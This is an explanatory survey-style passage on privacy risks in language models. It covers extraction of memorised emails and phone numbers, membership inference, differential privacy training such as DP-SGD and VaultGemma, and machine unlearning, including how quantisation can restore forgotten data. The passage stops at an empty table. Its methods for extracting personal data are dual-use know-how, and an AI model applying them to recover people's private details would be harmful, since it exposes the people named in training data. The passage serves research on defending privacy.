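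Luo and colleagues tested only models that are old and small by current standards, with between 560 million and 13 billion weights. They did not test fine-tuned models or attackers with access to the weights. The first test used greedy decoding, so it gave each prompt only one try. Their filter for hints may also remove some real memorisation. If a prompt contains the name Anna Berg and the model outputs her address, the filter discards the case whether the model guessed the address or memorised it.

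Maricato (*Leak It*, 2026) got a very different result with a version of Pythia that has 6.9 billion weights. He took 500 documents from its training data, each containing a real email address or phone number. For each document, he prompted the model 32 times with the text just before the address or number. He counted a leak only if the model produced the exact address or number and did not also produce it after text from an unrelated document. By this measure, 83 of the 500 documents (16.6 per cent) leaked. The rate was 21.3 per cent for email addresses and 9.5 per cent for phone numbers.

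The rate rose with model size, from 5.6 per cent for a version with 410 million weights. It was about three times as high in computer code and similar files (35.8 per cent) as in ordinary prose (12.1 per cent). Maricato also compared two versions with 2.8 billion weights, one of them trained on data without near-duplicate documents. That version leaked slightly more, but the difference could easily be chance, and the test was too small to detect a modest benefit from removing near-duplicates.

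Nazare, Profico and colleagues (2026) also reported high extraction rates in *Cross-Lingual Transferability of Training Data Extraction Attacks to Recover Memorized PII*. They tested seven open models on English web pages containing 4,695 email addresses, 3,000 phone numbers and 9,005 Twitter handles. GPT-J, a mainly English model with 6 billion weights, reproduced 726 of the email addresses and 495 of the phone numbers with one try at each.

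| Study | Model | Tries per prompt | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | mGPT, 13 billion weights | 1 | 1.08% | 0.23% |
| Nazare and colleagues | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 1 | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| Maricato | Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | 32 | 21.3% | 9.5% |

Hints in the prompt could explain part of the disagreement. Maricato's check excludes addresses that the model outputs whatever the prompt, but it doesn't exclude good guesses. If the prompt names Anna Berg and her university, a model may work out her address from those details, and it would be unlikely to output that address after an unrelated document. His 21.3 per cent probably includes some guessed addresses. Phone numbers are harder to guess, so the 9.5 per cent is better evidence of memorisation, unless the prompts contained nearly identical numbers, as many did in Luo and colleagues' study.

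Guessing is unlikely to explain all the leaks. When Nazare and colleagues paraphrased the English prompts, the models leaked only about a quarter to a third as many email addresses and Twitter handles. A model that was only working out addresses from names would probably have done nearly as well with the paraphrases. The drop also means that an attacker who doesn't have the original text will usually recover much less.

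Close translations preserved more of the leaks than paraphrases did, at least in multilingual models. Qwen2.5, a Chinese model with 7 billion weights, produced 328 of the email addresses after English prompts, and between 193 and 227 after prompts in French, German, Italian or Spanish. GPT-J's total fell much more sharply, from 726 to about 110. Searches for a sample of the translations found no copies online, so the models had probably never seen them. A developer who tests a multilingual model's protections only in English may therefore miss leaks in other languages.

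Models can also leak email addresses when the prompt contains no hints. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave GPT-J 5,000 prompts laid out like an email but naming nobody. The answers contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails. Luo and colleagues' largest model produced only 140 real addresses in 640,000 answers. Enron's emails probably repeat the same addresses many times, and the company's standard address format makes them easier to guess, but the contrast suggests that results from one model and dataset don't reliably predict results from another.

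These studies used small open models because researchers can look up what was in the training data. The companies behind the main chatbots keep their data secret, so outsiders can't sample real phone numbers from it and count how many the models output. The four models that Ahmed and colleagues tested are from 2025. Later models may be larger, which tends to increase memorisation, but they may also have better safeguards, so we can't tell from those results whether leaks have since become more or less common.

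### Medical records

There is less evidence on clinical models. DHInsights' *How to make sure LLMs aren’t generating memorized outputs* (2026) describes MIT-led research that found models were more likely to leak information when the person writing the prompt already knew a lot about the patient. In some cases, an attacker would need the dates and values of several laboratory tests. Someone with that much information may have little left to learn from the model, and a leaked diagnosis is much more serious than a leaked blood count, so an extraction rate alone is a poor measure of harm.

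DHInsights also cites research from Franklin University in which ChatGPT 4 produced exact copies of training text for 2.4 per cent of prompts, compared with 1 to 1.4 per cent for specialised medical models. These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI has not published ChatGPT's training data, and because the researchers counted matches as short as a phrase, which a model could easily produce without having memorised it.

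Some medical models learn from structured records, such as lists of diagnoses and test results, rather than prose. According to *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025), researchers have not yet settled what memorisation means for these models. Two patients with the same common illness may have very similar records, so a model can predict much of one patient's record from general patterns.

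### Membership inference

Membership inference reveals less than extraction, because the attacker learns only whether a particular text was in the training data. That can still be a serious leak. If a developer trained a model only on the records of people with HIV, anyone who could show that a person's record was included would know that person had HIV.

Researchers usually score these attacks by the chance that the attack ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the training data. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on text containing email addresses, and most scores were between 0.5 and 0.6.

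High scores can also be misleading. Maricato built a classifier that used only the words in each text, not the language model. It scored 0.97 on one popular benchmark because the texts from outside the training data were about later events. On a fairer benchmark it scored 0.65, and adding information from the model's answers made no significant difference.

The average can hide people at much higher risk. Most of the 500 documents in Maricato's extraction test leaked nothing, but 83 leaked an exact address or number. He cites research on medical classifiers in which the average score was close to chance but some patients' records were highly exposed. He also cites *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025), in which Hayes and other researchers found that retraining the same model with different random choices could change the verdict on whether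 a particular text was in the training data, even if the average score hardly moved.

### Why a failed extraction doesn't prove absence

As *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains, a failed extraction doesn't necessarily mean that a model has not memorised the text.

A model may refuse to output text that it has memorised. GPT-4.1's figure was only 4.0 per cent because the model refused to continue at the end of the novel's first chapter. Ahmed and colleagues extracted more text from the same model with a more intensive version of their procedure, so the later chapters were still in its weights.

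Another reason is that the text may be too improbable to appear in any realistic number of tries. Llama 3.1 had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* by Cooper and colleagues' measure, but only 12.3 per cent of the book was in passages that would almost certainly appear word for word within 100,000 tries. The least probable memorised passages had about a one in 10²¹ chance of appearing on each try. At 1,000 tries a second, an attacker would need about seven times the age of the universe to be reasonably sure of seeing one of them.

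A person whose details were that improbable would be safe from an attacker who kept repeating the same prompt, but a different prompt could make those details much more likely. An attacker with access to the model's probabilities could also use Cooper and colleagues' method for finding near-matches, which follows the most promising continuations at each step instead of choosing them at random. It can find some improbable passages with about as much computation as 20 random tries.

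## Can training carry a mathematical guarantee of privacy?

Developers can get a mathematical guarantee by training a language model with differential privacy, which puts a proven limit on how much any one unit of training data can change the model. The proof holds even if no one understands how the model works. Google trained a whole model this way in 2025, but its guarantee covers each short stretch of text rather than each person, and the model is much less capable than ordinary models of its size.

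### The definition

Suppose a developer could train a model twice, once on a dataset D that includes a forum post with Dave's phone number, and once on D′, the same dataset without the post. Training involves random choices, so either dataset could lead to many different models. Differential privacy requires the chances of ending up with any particular kind of model to be similar in both cases:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

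M is the training procedure, and M(D) is the model it produces from D. S is any collection of possible models, such as all those that complete "call Dave on" with his number. The left-hand side is the chance that training on D produces a model in S. The inequality must hold for every S and for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit, in either order.

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two chances can differ. If ε and δ were both zero, the chances would have to be equal, and the model couldn't learn anything from its data. At ε = 2, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so if training without Dave's post had a one in a million chance of producing a model that completes the phrase with his number, training with the post could raise that chance to about 7.4 in a million. At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000.

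The number δ (delta) is an allowance for cases in which the limit fails. It has to be tiny, because a program that published one randomly chosen record out of a million would satisfy the inequality with ε = 0 and δ equal to one in a million, even though it would expose somebody every time.

The privacy blogger Ted explains that the guarantee holds even against an attacker who knows the entire dataset except for whether the target is in it.

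### How private training works

The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the software takes a batch of examples and calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers (one for each weight) showing how to change the weights to make the correct tokens more probable. It then adjusts the weights and moves on to the next batch. DP-SGD changes each step as follows:

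1. The software picks a batch at random, giving every example the same small chance of selection.
2. It calculates a separate gradient for each example, rather than one for the whole batch.
3. It "clips" each gradient by shrinking any that is longer than a fixed limit, C. In a model with only two weights, the gradient (3, 4) has length 5. If C is 1, the software shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8), which points in the same direction but has length 1.
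4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every number in the total. The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ × C, where σ is the "noise multiplier".
5. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the weights.
6. A program called a privacy accountant works out how much privacy the training has used up so far, in terms of ε and δ.

Clipping limits how far Dave's post can move the weights in one step, and the noise hides whether it moved them at all. The model can still learn grammar because thousands of examples in each batch push the weights in the same direction, and their combined push is much larger than the noise. No other example pushes the model towards Dave's number, so the noise can hide his post's effect. Choosing batches at random adds further protection because an attacker doesn't know which steps used the post.

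The proof depends only on the clipping limit, the amount of noise, the number of steps and the chance of selection, so it holds even for a model that no one can interpret. The guarantee also covers anything people later do with the weights, including using prompts that nobody has thought of yet. A thief who copies the weights can learn no more from them about Dave's post than the noisy updates revealed.

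The guarantee depends on whether the software follows the procedure in the proof. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, point out that most implementations shuffle the data and divide it into equal batches, because this is faster, but report ε as if they had selected each example independently. Shuffling has a weaker provable guarantee, so the true ε may be higher than the reported one. An outside auditor could find this engineering mistake by reading the code.

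Ertan and van Dijk also prove that the noise can't be very small. For one pass through the data with M updates, either

σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M)

or an attacker can do much better than guessing. With 100,000 updates, the threshold is about 0.21. Below it, the best attacker can tell whether a record was in the data with an error rate of at most 27 per cent, both for records that were in it and for records that were not. Raising the number of updates to a million lowers the threshold only to 0.19. But this result assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update, whereas the users of a chatbot see only what the finished model outputs. Actual leakage may therefore be well below what the mathematics allows.

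### VaultGemma

Google's VaultGemma, released in September 2025, was the largest open language model trained entirely with differential privacy. According to its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), it has 1 billion weights and was trained on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as Gemma 2, one of Google's ordinary models. Its guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in 9 billion. The privacy unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, a little under 800 words.

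Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips, with a noise multiplier of 0.61 and about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The 13 trillion training tokens fill roughly 13 billion sequences, so each sequence had about a one in 25,000 chance of entering any given batch and would have been used around four times. Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement, that the engineers started with ordinary uniform batches but switched to random selection to get the best guarantee for the least noise.

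Google then ran the standard extraction test on about a million samples of the training data. It found no exact matches, and no approximate matches differing by up to 10 per cent. Every ordinary Gemma model it tested had memorised a detectable amount. If the samples were representative, the true rate on this test is probably below about three in a million. The test can miss text that a model produces only after many tries, but the proof also limits what more persistent attackers can learn.

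This protection costs a lot of capability. Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of the same size, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 (1.5 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |

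Google says private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from five years earlier. Gemma 3 also had a newer training recipe, so privacy may not account for its whole lead over the privately trained model. That lead is largest on TriviaQA, which tests knowledge of individual facts.

No developer appears to have released a larger model with this kind of guarantee since. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *VaultGemma* page still presented the version with 1 billion weights as the company's private model. The leading chatbots use far larger models, and none of those models is known to have such a guarantee for all its training data.

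### From one sequence to one person

To see what an ε of 2 means, consider an attacker who wants to know whether Google trained VaultGemma on a particular sequence. If we ignore δ, the definition leads to a simple rule, which Ted derives:

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

An attacker who starts 50 per cent certain has odds of 1 to 1. With ε = 2, those odds can rise to at most 7.4 to 1, or 88 per cent certainty. An attacker who starts at 1 per cent can reach only about 7 per cent. A real attacker may learn much less.

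The limit weakens quickly when text is repeated, because the guarantee applies to each copy separately. Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although most sources contributed each document fewer than three times. For seven copies together, ε is 7 × 2 = 14. The odds can then rise by a factor of 1.2 million, which would take the attacker's confidence from 50 per cent to 99.9999 per cent. A guarantee this weak is practically useless for hiding whether Google used the text.

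Long documents have the same problem even if they appear only once. A court judgment of 5,000 tokens takes up at least five sequences, so its ε is at least 10. A local politician named in 200 news stories would have an ε of 400 or more. Google's filters may also miss near-copies, each of which counts separately. Sinha and McKenna write that VaultGemma "essentially does not know" a fact that appears in only one sequence, but can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

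The guarantee still helps private individuals, because an ordinary model might memorise a phone number from a single forum post and VaultGemma should not. It gives much less protection to people whose details appear on many pages. Some of them are public figures, but others are victims of reported crimes or online harassment, who may need protection most.

A developer could instead use a person as the privacy unit, which Sinha and McKenna recommend when it is clear which data belongs to which user. The developer would limit how many examples each person contributes, then add enough noise to hide all of them together. This is difficult even with a company's own messages, since an email belongs to its sender and everyone who receives it. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) defines a guarantee for examples that belong to several people. To provide it, a developer must choose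 a subset of the data in which nobody is linked to more than a set number of examples. A simple greedy algorithm for choosing the subset worked about as well as more elaborate ones in most of the paper's tests. A stricter limit reduces the noise needed but requires discarding more data.

On the open web, nobody knows which text belongs to whom. *Five things privacy experts know about AI* calls protecting individual people in such data "fundamentally impossible". Knowing who wrote each text wouldn't be enough, because a guarantee for everything Alice wrote would not cover Bob's messages about her divorce. Brown and colleagues also give the example of a company credit card number that many employees share, which would appear in messages from all of them.

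### What the guarantee means for extraction

An attacker who wants Dave's phone number has a harder task than one who wants to know whether his post was in the training data. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026), in *Beyond Indistinguishability*, cite a formula that limits the chance of reconstructing a piece of training data:

chance of a correct guess ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/p₀) + δ

Here p₀ is the chance of guessing correctly without the model. For a random ten-digit number, p₀ is one in 10 billion. At ε = 2, and again ignoring δ, the model can raise this to at most about seven in 10 billion. If the number appeared in seven sequences, the limit would be about one in 8,000, so the guarantee would still give Dave some protection. If it appeared in twelve, the limit would be 73 per cent.

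The limit is much higher for information that is easy to guess. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of guessing Anna Berg's email address from her name, training with ε = 2 can raise that chance to at most 45 per cent. Differential privacy limits how much the training data adds to the attacker's chances, which may already have been high. Liu and colleagues therefore argue that it doesn't guarantee that training text won't appear in a model's output. The problem is more serious for famous books, which a model can learn from quotations across the web, than for random strings such as phone numbers.

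The guarantee also covers only the data used in private training. *VaultGemma*'s protection does not extend to records that a company later adds by fine-tuning or to anything a user types into the context. *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs* (2026) confirmed the lack of protection for fine-tuning data by planting test strings at that stage.

### The effect on factual accuracy

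Private training treats rare facts worth learning the same way as rare facts someone would want to keep secret. If the date of a battle and a patient's diagnosis each appear in only one training sequence, DP-SGD limits how much the model can learn about either. Feldman argues that models have to memorise rare examples to do well on them, which suggests that this protection makes models less accurate on rare facts.

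Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that models trained with differential privacy produce more false statements, rather than simply leaving out what they haven't learned. They fine-tuned GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, using sequences of 512 tokens as the privacy unit. These included 124 articles about AI and 231 about science that were written after GPT-J's original training data was collected. They then gave the model the titles and had it write the articles. An automated method called FactScore split each result into separate claims and checked them against the real article.

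On the AI topics, the model fine-tuned without differential privacy got 37.7 per cent of its claims right. With differential privacy, the score fell to 33.8 per cent at ε = 16 and 31.6 per cent at ε = 8, though only the drop at ε = 8 was too large to be chance. GPT-J scored 32.9 per cent before any fine-tuning, so at ε = 8 the model seems to have learned no useful facts from the articles. On the science topics, many of which had probably appeared in GPT-J's original training data, the score fell only from 56.1 to 53.5 per cent at ε = 8.

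Ramesh and colleagues also asked computer science students to rate claims from 30 of the AI articles. Among the articles that had scored well on FactScore, the students found that the source supported 54 per cent of claims after ordinary fine-tuning and 32 per cent after fine-tuning with ε = 16. The students often disagreed with the automated checker about which claims had support, so the exact FactScore figures are uncertain, but both methods found less support with ε = 16.

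VaultGemma showed a larger gap. It scored 43.2 per cent on the AI topics, compared with 51.9 for Gemma 3 1B, and 39.5 per cent on the science topics, compared with 50.4. GPT-2 scored 39.1 per cent on the science topics even though OpenAI released it before any of those articles existed. VaultGemma had probably trained on the articles and gained almost nothing from them.

The likely cause is that noise flattens the model's predictions. An ordinary model gives most of the probability to one token, while a private one spreads it over more candidates, many of them wrong. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on made-up facts about the capitals of fictional places. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and at ε = 13 or below the model didn't learn even those. The facts made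 up only 580 sentences per pass, and private training works much better with large datasets, so VaultGemma probably needs far less repetition. Further training might reduce the harm if it could teach a private model to express uncertainty instead of making false claims, but Ramesh and colleagues didn't test this.

### Why private models are small

In ordinary training, developers can usually improve a model by making it larger and using more computation. Researchers describe the expected improvement with formulas called scaling laws. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out scaling laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They trained versions of BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, with 4.5 million to 778 million weights, at 18 levels of noise. They then estimated the best way to use a given amount of computation, assuming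 that each person contributes one sequence.

The most important quantity is the noise divided by the batch size. The software adds the noise once per batch, so a larger batch leaves less noise per example. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), the best batch size for a language model rose from 32–64 examples to 1,024–4,096 at ε = 8. The paper also tested Muon, a newer rule for updating the weights, but a private version of the older Adam method gave the best result overall.

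Large batches use computation that could otherwise train a larger model. McKenna and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, the best private model is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size is about 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion without privacy. A common rule for ordinary training is 20 tokens per weight, while private training at an ε between 1 and 10 typically needs 1,000 to 100,000. VaultGemma was trained on about 53,000 tokens per weight, counting repeats.

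More computation improves a privately trained model only up to a point. With data from 100 million people and ε = 1, the benefit levelled off at around 10²⁰ operations and a model of 114 million weights. To improve the model further, the developer needs data from more people or a weaker privacy guarantee. McKenna and colleagues estimate that optimally training a model with a billion weights could take data from a billion people, at an ε of about 10.

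This is why the choice of privacy unit matters so much for VaultGemma. By counting sequences, Google had roughly 13 billion units, more than the number of people alive. If it had counted people instead, it would have had fewer units and would have needed to hide many sequences for each person. Training the same model would then have required much more noise or a much higher ε.

Even a very weak guarantee has this drawback. At ε = 1,000, the limit on membership inference is meaningless, yet McKenna and colleagues found that the best balance of tokens and weights was still closer to the best balance at ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training. Some earlier work they cite suggests that even such high values of ε can help against reconstruction.

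### Fine-tuning with differential privacy

Most developers who use differential privacy avoid these drawbacks by starting with an ordinary model and applying DP-SGD only when they fine-tune it on sensitive records. The model has already learned grammar and general facts, so it has much less to learn from the private data. The benefit is clearest for images. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, cite a classifier with no earlier training that reached 39 per cent accuracy on a standard test at ε = 8. One that had first trained on 4 billion web images reached 87 per cent with a much stronger guarantee, ε = 1.

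Language models benefit too. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) reported competitive results on a range of language tasks. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) found that privately fine-tuned models wrote working code about as often as ordinary ones at ε values of 0.1, 1 and 10, and memorised less. They were slightly worse at predicting new text from the private dataset, especially at low ε. This fits Ramesh and colleagues' finding that private fine-tuning left existing knowledge largely intact but made new facts harder to learn.

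Tramèr and colleagues object to calling such models private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages at ε = 0.1, a very strong guarantee. A customer, Peter W., types "The phone number of Peter W. is:" and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee covers only the messages, and that GPT-2 had already learned the number from a document Peter once sent to the government. Although the company is imaginary, GPT-2 really had memorised the number. Tramèr and colleagues argue that people would reasonably see this as a breach of privacy, and might come to distrust differential privacy even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

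Tramèr and colleagues argue that a company would struggle to explain the guarantee clearly, because people already find differential privacy hard to understand, and dividing their data into a protected part and an unprotected part makes it harder. *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (2023) points out that the guarantee from fine-tuning also fails for people whose information appears in both parts, because the original training used their data without clipping or noise.

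Another objection is that the good results may come from easy tests. Much of the research uses "private" data that closely resembles the public data, such as training on one set of web text and then privately fine-tuning on another. Hospital notes may be very different from public text. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge a later study that nearly matched the best accuracy of non-private training on medical images, including chest X-rays, although it didn't measure how much the public training had helped. For language models, Ramesh and colleagues' results partly support the objection, because private fine-tuning did worst on the AI topics that were newest to the model.

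Fine-tuning data may also be harder to protect when it resembles the model's original training data. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia on several datasets and tried membership inference, where guessing scores 0.5. Without differential privacy, the attack was almost perfect. At ε = 8, it averaged 0.78 on data similar to Pythia's original training data and 0.73 on less similar data. This difference is small and varied with the fine-tuning method.

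At ε = 0.1, the average scores were still 0.64 and 0.61. These are suspiciously high, because the definition limits the expected score of any attack at that ε to about 0.52. The excess may come from differences between the texts inside and outside the training set, from chance in a small number of training runs, or from an error in the private training. Attack scores like these help check whether an implementation works, but they don't change what a correct proof establishes.

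Developers can deal with the unprotected first stage in a few ways. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) explores using only a small amount of public data and training privately on the rest. Ted suggests building a smaller model for one task, using only data that the developer fully understands. A company could also start with VaultGemma and fine-tune it with DP-SGD, so that both stages carry a guarantee. The two ε values would add up for any sequence that appeared in both stages, and the company would have to accept a much weaker model than its competitors use.

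## Can a trained model be made to forget a person?

A developer can guarantee that a person's data has no effect on a model by retraining it from scratch without that data, but retraining a large model costs too much to repeat for every deletion request. Cheaper methods adjust the existing weights so that the model stops producing the information. Models often pass the standard tests afterward, then produce the information again once someone compresses them or trains them a little further. Even a fully retrained model can sometimes output a fact about the person by inferring it from other data.

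### Retraining without the data

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if its developer had never trained it on certain data. Suppose Dave, the plumber, asks an AI company to remove his forum post from its chatbot. The company can delete the post from the training data and train a new model from scratch. The post can't have affected the new model's weights, whether or not anyone understands how the model works.

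Other methods try to get the same result for less. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, set out the usual definition of success:

Pr[U ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A ∈ R] + δ

A is a model retrained without the data, U is the original model after unlearning, and R is any set of possible models. The inequality must also hold with U and A swapped. It has the same form as differential privacy, but it compares an edited model with a retrained one. If ε and δ are both zero, the method is as good as retraining. The definition concerns probabilities across many training runs, so nobody can confirm that a method meets it by examining a single edited model.

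Retraining removes only what the model learned from the deleted text. If two of Dave's customers also posted his number, the new model may still output it. Triantafillou and colleagues call removing the effect of particular texts "untraining". They would reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole subject or behaviour, including what the model learned from texts that nobody listed. They class deleting a user's data as untraining, but Dave probably wants the chatbot to stop giving out his number, wherever the model learned it.

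The company therefore has to decide which texts to remove. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, ask whether a request to delete someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures with the person only in the background. Bob's messages about Alice's divorce raise the same problem for text.

Retraining also throws away weeks or months of computation. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company could collect requests and retrain once for each batch, but it might still have to retrain many times, and Dave's number would stay in the chatbot until the next round.

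### Splitting the data into shards

A developer can reduce the computation needed for retraining by planning for deletion before training starts. In a scheme called SISA, which the survey *SoK* (2026) describes as the main example, the developer divides the data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their outputs. If there are 20 shards and Dave's post is in one of them, the developer retrains only that shard's model, which takes about a twentieth of the computation. This provides the same guarantee as retraining everything. With more shards, each deletion takes less computation, but the developer has more models to train and maintain.

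The saving shrinks when information about one person is spread across shards. If Dave's number appears in 20 posts and the developer assigned posts to the 20 shards at random, about 13 shards will typically contain it. A company can avoid this by keeping each customer's records in a single shard, but nobody can sort the open web by person. Each model also learns from only a small part of the data. Bogen and colleagues note that a developer can't apply the scheme to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

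Some methods adjust a model's existing weights and come with a proof that the result is close to a retrained model. According to *Sample-Grained Approximate Unlearning with Provable Per-Sample Bounds* (2026), these proofs usually need extra assumptions and added noise, which can make large models worse. Most unlearning research on language models therefore uses methods without such proofs.

### Making the data less probable

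The simplest of these methods, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the tokens of the unwanted text less probable. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) explains that this process has no natural end. The probability of Dave's number can keep falling long after the model has stopped producing it, and the further changes to the weights start to damage unrelated abilities.

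Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, weakens the push as the text becomes less probable. For each text, it minimises

−(2/β) · log σ(−β · r), where r = log(p_now / p_before)

Here p_before and p_now are the text's probabilities under the original model and the current one, β is a setting, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). At the start, r is zero and the push is as strong as in gradient ascent. Suppose the original model gave Dave's number a probability close to 1, and unlearning has reduced this to one in 10 billion, the chance of guessing ten random digits. Then r is about −23. If β is 0.1, a common value, the push has fallen to 18 per cent of its original strength.

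This still may not protect the rest of the model. In *AGTAO*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that both gradient ascent and NPO reduced the general usefulness score of a version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights from 0.59 to 0.00. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for getting worse on a set of texts the model should remember. With NPO and one such penalty, the model scored 0.53 for usefulness, but a program that detects gibberish rated the fluency of its answers at 0.16, compared with 0.91 for a retrained model.

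Di Gennaro and colleagues instead stop the process once the original tokens no longer dominate the alternatives. They prove that if the original token has a probability of at most ρ at each of m positions in a passage, the model's chance of reproducing the whole passage exactly is at most ρ^m. If 40 tokens each have a probability of at most one half, that chance is less than one in a trillion. The bound applies only to that prompt, that exact wording and the model's weights at the time.

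### How TOFU and MUSE judge success

Retraining a large model just to compare it with an unlearned one is too expensive, so the standard tests use fine-tuning. In TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then try to make it forget the 400 about a chosen group of them. For comparison, they fine-tune another copy on only the other 3,600. Because the authors don't exist, that copy can't have learned about the chosen group from anywhere else.

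The main TOFU score, forget quality, compares how the unlearned model and a retrained one rate true and false answers about the forgotten authors. A statistical test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models behaved alike, and the score is the logarithm of that probability. A perfect match scores 0. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the original model scored −46.91 and their method, the best of those tested, scored −9.43. That corresponds to a probability below one in 10,000, so the unlearned model was still easy to distinguish from the retrained one.

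MUSE uses real text: BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. Researchers check whether the model continues the forgotten text word for word, whether it can answer questions about it, and whether it remains useful on related text, such as a fan encyclopaedia about the novels. They also try membership inference and calculate

attack score on the unlearned model / attack score on a retrained model − 1

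The result should be close to zero. A large value in either direction is bad, because a text that has become unnaturally improbable also stands out. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) warns that stock refusals and sudden drops in a text's probability can reveal which texts a developer tried to remove.

Some methods reported as successful may therefore remove too much. On the news articles, a model retrained without them scored 0.20 for word-for-word overlap and 0.21 for knowledge, since it can guess some words and facts. Li and colleagues' method scored 0.01 and 0.00. By the definition of unlearning, the retrained model's scores are the target, although Li and colleagues count lower scores as better.

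Both benchmarks also test facts the model learned during recent fine-tuning. A phone number a model learned during its main training, perhaps from several pages, may be harder to remove. As with extraction tests, passing doesn't prove that the information is gone from the weights.

### Recovery by rounding the weights

Companies often compress a model before releasing it by rounding its weights, which is called quantisation. The rounded weights need less memory, so the model can run on cheaper hardware. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give the basic formula for rounding a block of weights to N bits:

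rounded weight = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the block, ignoring sign) / 2^(N−1)

Suppose the largest weight in a block is 0.8. At 4 bits, Δ is 0.8/8, so the weights round to multiples of 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.29, both values round to 0.3 and the change disappears. At 8 bits, Δ is only 0.00625. The old weight rounds to about 0.319 and the new one to about 0.288, so the change is largely preserved.

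Rounding a model's weights can undo unlearning because developers deliberately keep the changes small to avoid damaging the model. Zhang and colleagues tested several unlearning methods on the MUSE benchmark. The methods designed to preserve usefulness left an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge in place before rounding, and 83 per cent after rounding to 4 bits. Larger changes survived rounding better but did more harm to the model's other abilities.

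In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) found that unlearning moved the average weight in a 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 by 0.00003. The 4-bit rounding used steps of 0.268, so more than 99.9 per cent of the weights rounded to the same value as before unlearning. Mishra and Mehreen report that rounding can restore 80 per cent or more of the forgotten knowledge. In one case, the model's knowledge score for the forgotten news fell from 64.4 to 24.3 after unlearning, then rose to 49.5 after rounding. That was close to the original model's score of 54.4 after the same rounding.

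They also propose pushing the model's outputs further from their original values so that the changes survive rounding, but their results offer little support for this remedy. After rounding to 4 bits, versions with the remedy scored between 24.2 and 37.0 for word-for-word recall of the forgotten news, compared with 24.4 without it. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou, 2026) concentrates the changes in a few layers of the model. It reports that this method resists the effects of rounding better than competing methods at both 8 and 4 bits, but doesn't claim a guarantee.

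In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) used TOFU to test seven methods on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. They trained a small set of added weights to do the forgetting and simulated rounding on those weights. Four methods reduced accuracy on the forgotten questions to below 4 per cent. Simulated 4-bit rounding raised it to between 5 and 26 per cent, while 8-bit rounding did not increase it.

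The 8-bit result is doubtful, however. The other three methods had failed to make the model forget, leaving accuracy at 58 to 64 per cent, yet the simulated 8-bit rounding reduced these scores to zero as well. It may simply have wiped out what the added weights had learned. Khan and Sohel also merged the added weights into the model and compressed it with real software, which reversed the pattern:

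| Accuracy on forgotten questions | Added weights, before rounding | Added weights, simulated 4-bit | Merged model, before rounding | Merged model, real 8-bit | Merged model, real 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
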